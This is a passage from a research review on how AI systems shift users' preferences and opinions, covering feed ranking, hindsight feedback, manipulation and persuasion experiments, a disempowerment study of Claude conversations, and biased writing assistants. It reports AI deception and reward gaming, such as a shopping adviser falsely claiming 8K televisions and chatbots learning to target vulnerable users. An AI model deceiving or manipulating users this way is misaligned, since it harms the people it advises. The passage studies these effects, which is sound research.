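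In the preprint of the same study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report that the tweets selected for engagement expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents afterwards, and they did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had selected.

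The researchers then made a third timeline for each user from the collected tweets that the user said they valued most. These timelines contained less angry, partisan and hostile material, but possibly more material that agreed with the user's existing views. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody used Twitter with such a feed, so it doesn't show how the feed would change people. Another limitation is that the survey question was about which tweets people wanted, and someone can want a tweet without endorsing what a year of similar tweets would do to them.

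In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between engagement and people's values on X (formerly Twitter). They collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that X's algorithm promoted among those posts correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

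Replies may explain part of this. People's likes and reposts fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so people who argue with a post may receive more posts of the same kind. The evidence is thin, with only 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. If the explanation is right, a platform could bring its feed closer to users' values by giving replies less weight, without surveying anyone.

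Ranking by stated preferences may reduce a platform's engagement somewhat. In experiments at Twitter, people spent more time with the engagement-based timeline than with the chronological one. But Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts can improve user retention. Many platforms already use such surveys to a small extent. Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so the platform has to predict most of them.

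### Asking after the consequences are known

People who rate advice as soon as they receive it have to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser has just influenced that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes hindsight feedback. After a chatbot gives advice, a separate simulation predicts what the user would do and what would follow. The evaluator sees the simulated outcome before rating the advice.

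The two ways of valuing a conversation differ in one place:

- Foresight: E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation
- Hindsight: E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from the simulator's model of the world

Here s is the state of the world, such as which features a television has. z is the user's state of mind after the conversation and determines what the user does next. θ is the user's preferences, and EU is the expected value of the consequences. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user believe the television is better than it is. That belief doesn't change the television in the simulation, as long as the simulator doesn't see the chatbot's claims.

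Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping advisers, using a larger Llama model to play the customers, rate the advice and simulate the outcomes. The adviser could see the products' features, but the customer couldn't. When advisers were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of customers' choices fell below zero. In one case, the adviser claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

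They then tested two trained advisers on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a product requirement, questioned the adviser, and decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and they could return it.

| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
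| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing has a value of 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement has a value of −1. The value of buying a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Immediate satisfaction hardly differed between the advisers, so a company that measured only that would have missed the harm.

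The experiment shows that hindsight can correct feedback based on false expectations, but not that it protects people's preferences, because the researchers gave participants the requirement their purchase had to meet. The theory also keeps preferences (θ) fixed. If an adviser convinced a shopper that she needed 8K and then sold her a good 8K television, she would be satisfied in hindsight, and the training would reward the adviser for changing what she wanted.

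People who bought nothing received no further information before giving their hindsight rating. An adviser could therefore put someone off a suitable product without the person finding out, as the booking chatbot did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Simulating the purchase of a television is also much easier than simulating whether a companion chatbot will leave someone lonelier in a year. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations with several stages will need more adaptive simulations.

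### Reflecting with the help of a language model

A reward model can also learn from a person's reasons. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that discusses examples with a person and turns the conversation into a reward model for that person alone.

The system first shows the person a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks for criticism. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others to consider. The person responds and can revise their view. The system then asks about the example for which its reward model makes the least certain prediction. This is the one with the highest value of 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities the model gives to two opposing verdicts, such as "respectful" and "disrespectful". To score new behaviour, a language model reads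 the whole conversation and predicts the person's verdict.

In one study, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled farmer behaved respectfully while picking apples near its neighbours' orchards. In another, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The conversations took about 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. Afterwards, each participant labelled 50 cases, some of which the researchers used to test the predictions.

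| Prediction method | Respectful farming | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Same examples and explanations, without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The farming figures are balanced accuracies, so guessing would score 50%. The reflective method outperformed the neural networks in the farming study, where people disagreed more about the right verdict, and it needed only four examples from each person. In the car study, where people agreed more, the ordinary networks did better, although they used far more labels. The car study had only nine participants, so its estimate of the benefit of reflection is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4 to 27 percentage points).

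Several participants broadened their definition of respect after the system suggested features they had not considered. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be one. But participants labelled the test cases after their conversation with the system. If the system had moved them towards definitions it had proposed, that alone would have made its predictions more accurate. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask people to label some cases before the conversation, and give another group a conversation about something else.

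### Objections to relying on endorsement

That result supports the more general objection that asking people about their preferences can change them. In a classic experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. One reply is that reflection is supposed to change people's answers. The danger is greatest when the system being assessed also asks the questions, since it can word them to its advantage. An independent interviewer avoids that conflict of interest. Putting the same questions to people who haven't used the system gives an estimate of how much the questions alone change the answers.

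Alice wants a burger, wishes she didn't, and may also wish she worried less about food. Ashton and Franklin allow any number of these levels of preference, but nothing makes a higher level more authoritative. Diet advertising may have produced her wish not to want the burger. Frankfurt argued that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. An interviewer can stop once Alice has no further opinion, but if her wishes still conflict, what she endorses won't determine what the assistant should do. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would then help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best.

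Many people have no settled view. One participant in the car study described relying on "vibes" in difficult cases, and participants in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues sometimes changed their answers when nobody was trying to influence them. Interviewers can offer "I don't know" as an answer, and developers can treat that answer as not giving permission to deliberately change the person's preferences. This rule is cautious, but it would also stop a tutor from trying to make a pupil love algebra if she doesn't know whether she would like to.

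People can also endorse preferences they formed in bad conditions. Tan and colleagues cite work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people adapt their wishes to what is available. Someone with no friends nearby may sincerely approve of spending every evening with a chatbot. Her approval is weak evidence that she would choose this if she had company.

Tan and colleagues go further, arguing that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. The group includes Carroll, Ashton and Franklin, whose earlier papers tried to protect or learn users' preferences. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a system should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected should agree on. Under such a standard, a shopping adviser shouldn't lie about a television, regardless of what the shopper wants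 or how pleased she is afterwards. Checking whether the adviser lied is easier than working out what the shopper would prefer on reflection.

Role standards can't entirely replace endorsement, though. Tan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that lets people's values grow through acceptable forms of exploration and reflection without manipulating them, but someone still has to find out whether the system manipulated its users. Tan and colleagues also treat reported preferences as information about what matters, and endorsement is useful in the same way. If many users object to how a system changed them, that is strong evidence against the system. Approval is weaker evidence in its favour, because the system may have produced it.

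### Asking before and after, with a comparison group

None of the studies above recorded which changes people would welcome, questioned them again after a period away from the system, and compared them with people who had not used it. An independent researcher could do all of this for a companion chatbot in three stages:

1. Two thousand volunteers say how much they want various things, such as time with friends, and which of these preferences they would like to change. They also say which means of influence they would accept. Many might accept facts and reminders but not attempts to make them feel guilty.
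2. The researcher randomly chooses half of them to use the chatbot for eight weeks, while the others do without it.
3. After two more weeks in which nobody uses it, the researcher asks both groups the same questions again. People whose answers have changed say whether they approve of the change. The researcher then shows the chatbot users relevant excerpts from their conversations and asks whether they approve of how the chatbot influenced them.

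Suppose some people end up wanting less time with friends than they did at the start. The invented figures below are percentages of each whole group.

| People who now want less time with friends | Chatbot users | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wished for this change beforehand | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| Did not wish for it, but approve now | 9% | 4% | 5 points |
| Did not wish for it, and disapprove now | 3% | 1% | 2 points |
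| All | 18% | 10% | 8 points |

The comparison group suggests that 10% would have changed in this way without the chatbot, so the chatbot's net effect is about 8 points. A test based only on final approval would flag 2 of those points but not the 5 in the middle row, which could include both people whom the chatbot manipulated into approving and people who discovered that they enjoy being alone.

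The earlier answers help the researcher decide where to look. They shouldn't work as a veto, because that would hold people to what they wanted ten weeks before. If the excerpts show that the chatbot often used methods people had rejected in advance, such as making them feel guilty for going out, their present approval counts for less. If it mostly asked them what they enjoyed, the change looks more like learning.

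With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 5-point difference would be about 2 points either way. The researcher couldn't tell from these figures which individuals the chatbot had changed. Serious harm to a small minority could also go undetected, such as harm to the vulnerable 2% of users whom a chatbot learned to target in simulations by Williams and colleagues. The researcher would need to recruit extra people from groups likely to be at risk and report their results separately.

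Outsiders can run this kind of trial without seeing the company's reward function, which is an advantage over safeguards in training. They need only access to the product and the volunteers' permission to read their conversations. The trial doesn't make the chatbot less useful unless someone acts on the results. But it takes ten weeks, by which time the company may have replaced the model, and it exposes volunteers to whatever harm it is meant to detect. Researchers could get earlier warnings by using measures of disempowerment, which are based on signs in conversations that a chatbot is taking over a user's judgement. These measures could also help them decide which excerpts to show.

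## Testing language models for influence on their users

Testers can measure a chatbot's attempts to manipulate people by counting how often it tries to make them feel guilty. They can measure changes in stated opinions by asking people for their views before and after a conversation. They can detect a lasting change in preferences only by returning months later to find out whether people want different things. A model can do badly on one of these measures and well on another, and published tests mostly cover manipulation attempts and stated opinions.

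### Attempts to manipulate and whether they work

The cheapest tests are benchmarks, which use fixed prompts or simulated conversations instead of human users. DarkBench, for example, tests for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and tricks that keep people talking, and PersuSafety tests whether a model refuses requests for unethical persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, argues that benchmarks without human participants can't show whether manipulation succeeds, because it succeeds only if a person changes their mind.

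The researchers therefore tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave a view on a public policy, on dividing money between a safe and a risky fund, or on which of two invented food supplements they preferred. They then learned more in one of three ways:

- They talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of pushing them in one direction and instructions to use manipulative techniques.
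- They talked to the model when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive them.
- They read cards that favoured one side, without any AI.

Afterwards they gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the additional manipulation often had no detectable effect on people's views or actions. Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less change, while attacks on other groups correlated with more. These correlations are exploratory, but they suggest that counting manipulative replies is a poor way to measure how much a model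 influences people.

Comparing the model with the cards can understate its influence, because the cards were also one-sided. The experiment measured what a conversation adds to biased reading, so a model exactly as persuasive as a biased leaflet would appear to have no effect. The model did best in finance and worst in health, where the cards worked unusually well. Results in India differed from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country is weak evidence about another.

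Only the supplement task measured something like a preference. But participants had formed that preference minutes earlier, about fictional products. Any change probably reflected new beliefs about side effects more than a new attitude to health.

### Signs of disempowerment in ordinary conversations

In these experiments, the researchers instructed the model to influence people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The study used software that summarises conversations without showing them to the researchers. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic.

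They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This gives three categories:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, the chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot.
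- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot. Someone who asks it to say whether they are a good person is a moderate case, and someone who trusts only its ethical guidance is a severe one.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their values, such as what to write to a partner.

Sharma and colleagues measured only the "potential" for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. A man who lets Claude write his break-up message, for example, may get exactly the message he would have wanted to send. They also recorded four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, for instance during a mental health crisis.

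A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of moderate counts as agreeing with a rating of severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise.

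| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% |
| Severe value judgement distortion potential | 0.01–0.1% |
| Severe action distortion potential | 0.01–0.1% |
| Severe user vulnerability | about 0.3% |
| Signs that reality distortion had occurred | 0.048% |
| Signs that action distortion had occurred | 0.018% |
| Signs that value judgement distortion had occurred | none found |

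Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up some 40% of use, so an average over all conversations understates the rate in these other topics.

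When Claude distorted users' view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing with what they already suspected rather than by inventing things, and users built on each confirmation. In conversations about values, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users usually asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Some people came back dozens of times for the exact wording of romantic messages, and a few regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

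The category closest to preference change is value judgement, and the researchers found no completed case of it in the December sample. This is weak reassurance, because they could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who had gradually adopted Claude's idea of a good relationship would see no harm to mention. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not track anyone's values over time.

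### What users and preference models reward

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential in any of the three categories, and for those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. It was well below average only where there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had already gone wrong. Those signs often included the users' own regret, so harm mostly lowers such ratings when the user has noticed it.

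The rating applied to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't tell whether it rose because the models changed, because users became more willing to confide in them, or because different people were giving ratings.

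Companies don't have to train directly on thumbs, because RLHF uses a preference model's predictions of people's ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would also favour disempowering ones:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the chatbot to decide something for the user.
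2. The researchers kept the 360 that most reliably produced such replies from a small model with instructions to be disempowering.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a grader labelled every reply as disempowering or not.
4. The preference model picked its favourite from N of these replies. A larger N gives it more choice, which imitates stronger training.

Suppose a share p of the replies to a prompt is disempowering. If the preference model's scores don't depend on whether a reply is disempowering, its top-scoring reply will be disempowering with probability p, however large N is. If it always scores disempowering replies lower than others, it will select one only when all N replies are disempowering, which has probability pᴺ. If it always scores them higher, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.5 and N = 8, the three probabilities are 50%, 0.4% and 99.6%.

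The real preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. As N grew, the share of its top-scored replies that were disempowering changed little. Training against this preference model would probably neither fix the problem nor make it much worse. The average could also hide differences between prompts, if the model scored disempowering replies higher than the alternatives for some prompts and lower for others.

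Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers should build preference models that explicitly reward empowerment, but it is hard to decide which replies should earn that reward. Their grader sometimes passed one reply and failed another with identical advice because only the first added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained on that grader could learn to add the phrase while still making people's decisions for them, much as Meta's chatbot learned to add needless goodbyes. Sharma and colleagues also suggest training on users' long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users periodically.

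### How far a conversation moves opinions

Controlled experiments compare people who talked to a persuasive model with people who didn't, so they can show the model's influence in a way that transcripts can't. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024, since updated to October 2025) describes one large study in which a single AI-written message moved views on policy by about 6 percentage points. In another, short dialogues with AI changed voters' preferences in three countries, and part of the effect lasted more than a month.

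*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

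| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them spent another eight hours studying it. They could practise against it and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it still led by 4.1 points.

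The AI lost its persuasive lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it match the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the experimental conditions the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. But the limits changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the result doesn't prove that making fewer claims was what made the AI less persuasive.

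Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader had made things up. Tests that count manipulative cues, such as guilt, fear or false urgency, could therefore miss a model that misleads many people by stating dozens of dubious facts in a calm, friendly tone.

In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, Claude Opus 4.6 and human canvassers each tried to persuade people to give Save the Children some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

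All the AI persuaders had instructions to persuade, unlike an ordinary chatbot. Experiments with opinionated writing assistants suggest, though, that a model can shift views without such instructions. The participants had also agreed to take part in paid conversations with strangers, and few people outside a study would talk to a campaigner's chatbot for 14 minutes.

### Whether the change lasts

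In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Of those in the first three experiments, 2,782 answered, most about ten months after their conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations four and a half months later.

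About a seventh of the AI's effect therefore remained for most of a year after one short conversation. Inattention or politeness towards the researchers would not fully explain this. But a company that measured opinions only at the end of a conversation would greatly overestimate its lasting effect.

Fewer experiments have studied people who use a chatbot every day. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use (Kirk et al., 2025; Luettgau et al., 2025), neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. However, a person's preferences can change while their well-being stays the same. For example, they may come to care less about their friends or more about money.

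Few controlled studies measure preferences. Views on policy are the closest measure, since a person's support for a tax may reflect their values. But the person may support it only because they now believe it will raise more revenue. Researchers could separate changes in values from changes in belief by also asking about the factual beliefs behind each view, then checking whether support shifted among people whose beliefs stayed the same.

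### Thresholds set by developers

Some companies use manipulation tests to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it monitors, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, and applied the new rules to Gemini 3 Pro that November. Under the current version of the rules, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm as a result. The company calls this threshold exploratory.

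Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests before it first releases a frontier model. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards, write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and get approval from an internal body before releasing it to the public. If the model reaches no threshold, the framework treats the risk as acceptable.

Two features make this a weak safeguard against gradual preference change. The lower thresholds that the company added in 2026, for harm that is significant but not severe, cover only weapons and risks from AI research and misaligned models. Manipulation has no such threshold, so a model that slightly shifts the preferences of millions of people may never trigger a response. The company may also take into account what other companies' models can do. If a rival has released an equally manipulative model with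 weaker safeguards, the company can count that as a reason to think its own model adds little risk. This reasoning makes release easier as persuasive models become common.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) likewise includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities that the company assesses, together with weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It chose to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. There is a case for this, because persuasion is hard to define as a dangerous capability when the same skill makes a good teacher. But a usage policy doesn't oblige a company to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

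### What a passed test rules out

A company might report that talking to its new model changes people's opinions no more than reading a leaflet does. If the experiment was large and honestly run, this rules out a big average effect from one conversation, on the topics tested and for people like the participants.

A small average shift doesn't rule out serious harm to a few users. If a model moved 2% of users by 40 points and no one else, the average shift would be 0.8 points. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which were unusually large, the margin of error on the AI's lead was about 1.5 points either way, so a shift of that size could go undetected. Disempowerment potential was more common among users who were vulnerable or dependent on the chatbot, which suggests testing those groups separately.

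Slow drift is harder to test for. If the 1.9 points that remained after ten months added up over ten conversations, a user would end up 19 points from where they began, but if each conversation only renewed the same effect, they would stay about 2 points away. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research. A company needs the answer to know whether it can learn anything about its daily users by testing a single conversation.

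If a test shows that a model is too persuasive, one remedy would be to make it wait a minute and a half and then write only about 50 words. Those limits removed the AI's advantage, but they would ruin the model as a product. Requiring accuracy would do the product much less harm. It might not make the model less persuasive, since true claims persuade about as well as false ones, but the people it persuaded would at least have better reasons for their views.

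Outsiders can run some of these tests. Hackenburg and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Company thresholds get less scrutiny. One commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The company chooses the tests, sets the alarm thresholds and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

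Only an AI company can repeat the disempowerment study on its users, because nobody else has their conversations. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification instructions, so a regulator could require other developers to run the same analysis and let an independent auditor check a sample of the ratings. Publishing the conversations would be unwise even if users agreed. The UK institute doesn't share most of its transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts labelled by how persuasive they were to train a more persuasive model.

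## Opinionated writing assistants and warnings about their bias

A writing assistant can change what people think without arguing with them. Someone writing an email about school exams might see a suggested ending to their sentence that praises exams, and accept it with one keystroke. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, call this latent persuasion. The model makes some views easier to express than others, much as a default option makes some choices easier, and the writer's opinion moves towards those views. This can happen unintentionally, because a model can favour some views without its users or developers knowing.

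The AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments argued openly, so a tester could find their arguments in the transcripts. Latent persuasion by a writing assistant is harder to spot because the text looks like the writer's own opinion. The simplest safeguard is to warn writers that the assistant may be biased, and researchers have tested such warnings.

### The social media experiment

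Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 508 people to write with an assistant that favoured social media, 491 to write with one that criticised it, and 507 to write without an assistant. The assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with hidden instructions about which side to take. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared at the end of their text. They could accept it word by word or keep typing.

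Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Without an assistant, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good for society and 38% that it is bad. The favourable assistant doubled the odds that a sentence argued for social media, and the critical one doubled the odds that it argued against. (The paper says "2.04 times more likely", but the figure comes from a logistic regression, which compares odds. Doubling the odds would raise a share of 28% to about 44%.)

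In a survey after the writing task, 35% of participants who had written without an assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the assistant favourable to social media. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount. Both shifts were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, but they followed a single task of about six minutes.

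Few participants noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed said its suggestions were unbalanced. About 20% of those who disagreed thought it had influenced their argument.

The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because people might then have felt bound by their answers. Afterwards, they asked participants what they had thought before it, and the assistant had slightly shifted those recollections too. The comparison between groups doesn't depend on these recollections, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. But as with views on policy, a changed answer may reflect new factual beliefs, for instance about bullying, rather than new values.

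### Whether participants were only saving time

Haste explains only part of the effect that Jakesch and colleagues found. Paid participants want to finish quickly, so they might accept sentences they don't believe. The researchers scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to +1 (it is good), and an assistant shifted the score by 0.29 points on average. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in less than 160 seconds and still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, which is ample time to write five sentences.

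The records of what people typed support this. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

This analysis covers what people wrote, not their survey answers. People also chose their own pace, and some may have written slowly because they were reading the suggestions carefully. The survey is better evidence against convenience as the explanation, because ticking "yes" takes no more effort than ticking "no", so adopting the assistant's view saved no time.

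### Five more topics, and a warning

Several of the same researchers ran two further experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. They released a preprint in 2024, and *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

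In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group had no help, and another saw GPT-3.5 suggestions of about 24 words each that favoured testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without an assistant. On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those without help. The difference is about an eighth of the scale's length, similar to the effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders, although the topics and scales differ too much for a close comparison.

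The list had less effect than the assistant, so the availability of new arguments can't fully explain the shift. But the difference may reflect how much attention people paid to the arguments, since they can skim a list, whereas suggestions appear one at a time where the writer is looking.

About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, yet their attitudes also shifted. This comparison is weaker than the main one because these people chose to ignore the suggestions and may have differed from the others to begin with.

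Unlike the 2023 study, the second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who used it moved towards its position, while those without it did not change their views. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the participants with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

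The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. They expected the warnings to help, because similar ones have reduced the effect of misinformation, but neither made the shift smaller. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Accounts differ on how explicit the warning was. Dolan describes a statement that the tool was biased, while Science News compares it to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A vague notice would be a weaker test of whether warnings work. The experiment also divided about 1,100 people among several conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit from the warning.

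### How suggestions change what people write about

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how suggestions affect the way people form ideas. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant. The interviewer replayed each person's writing session, paused it at key moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the person had been thinking.

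People usually begin writing by recalling what they know and have experienced. In these sessions, suggestions often appeared while participants were still thinking, and participants stopped to judge them. One said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Many accepted a suggestion if they agreed with it, or merely didn't disagree. They then reworded it or added an example from their own lives, but usually kept its main point. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

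One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence, because some people wrote a rebuttal and so still discussed the assistant's topic. Participants felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked, but they couldn't control which ideas the assistant showed them.

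Nineteen interviews can show that people react in these ways and how it feels to them, but not how common the reactions are or whether they cause changes of opinion. None of the interviewees wrote without an assistant for comparison, and people can't report an influence they haven't noticed. One participant denied being influenced on the grounds that they had rejected some of the suggestions.

Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic was associated with four times the odds that the topic appeared in the essay, and 1.65 times the odds that people wrote about it in their own words. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the writer had begun. Someone who had already started a sentence about addiction, for example, would be likely to get a suggestion about addiction.

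Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people with no assistant, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about. But the data come from the original experiment, so they don't independently confirm that the assistants also changed people's opinions.

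### Why warnings may fail

A warning is supposed to make people discount what the assistant contributes, which is difficult if they can't tell its contribution from their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help, and asked them a week later which ideas and sentences had come from the AI. When the AI had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the source of the idea were 95% lower than when the person had done both. Participants also overestimated how well they remembered.

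Reactive writing produces this kind of mixture, because people express a suggested idea in their own words. Even a writer who takes a warning seriously may be unable to apply it a week later. But Zindulka and colleagues did not measure opinions. Forgetting is also less likely to explain Williams-Ceci and colleagues' results, because their participants answered the survey soon after writing.

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three other possible explanations:

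- People adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written.
- People infer their opinion from what they have written.
- The assistant's arguments come to mind more easily when people consider the issue.

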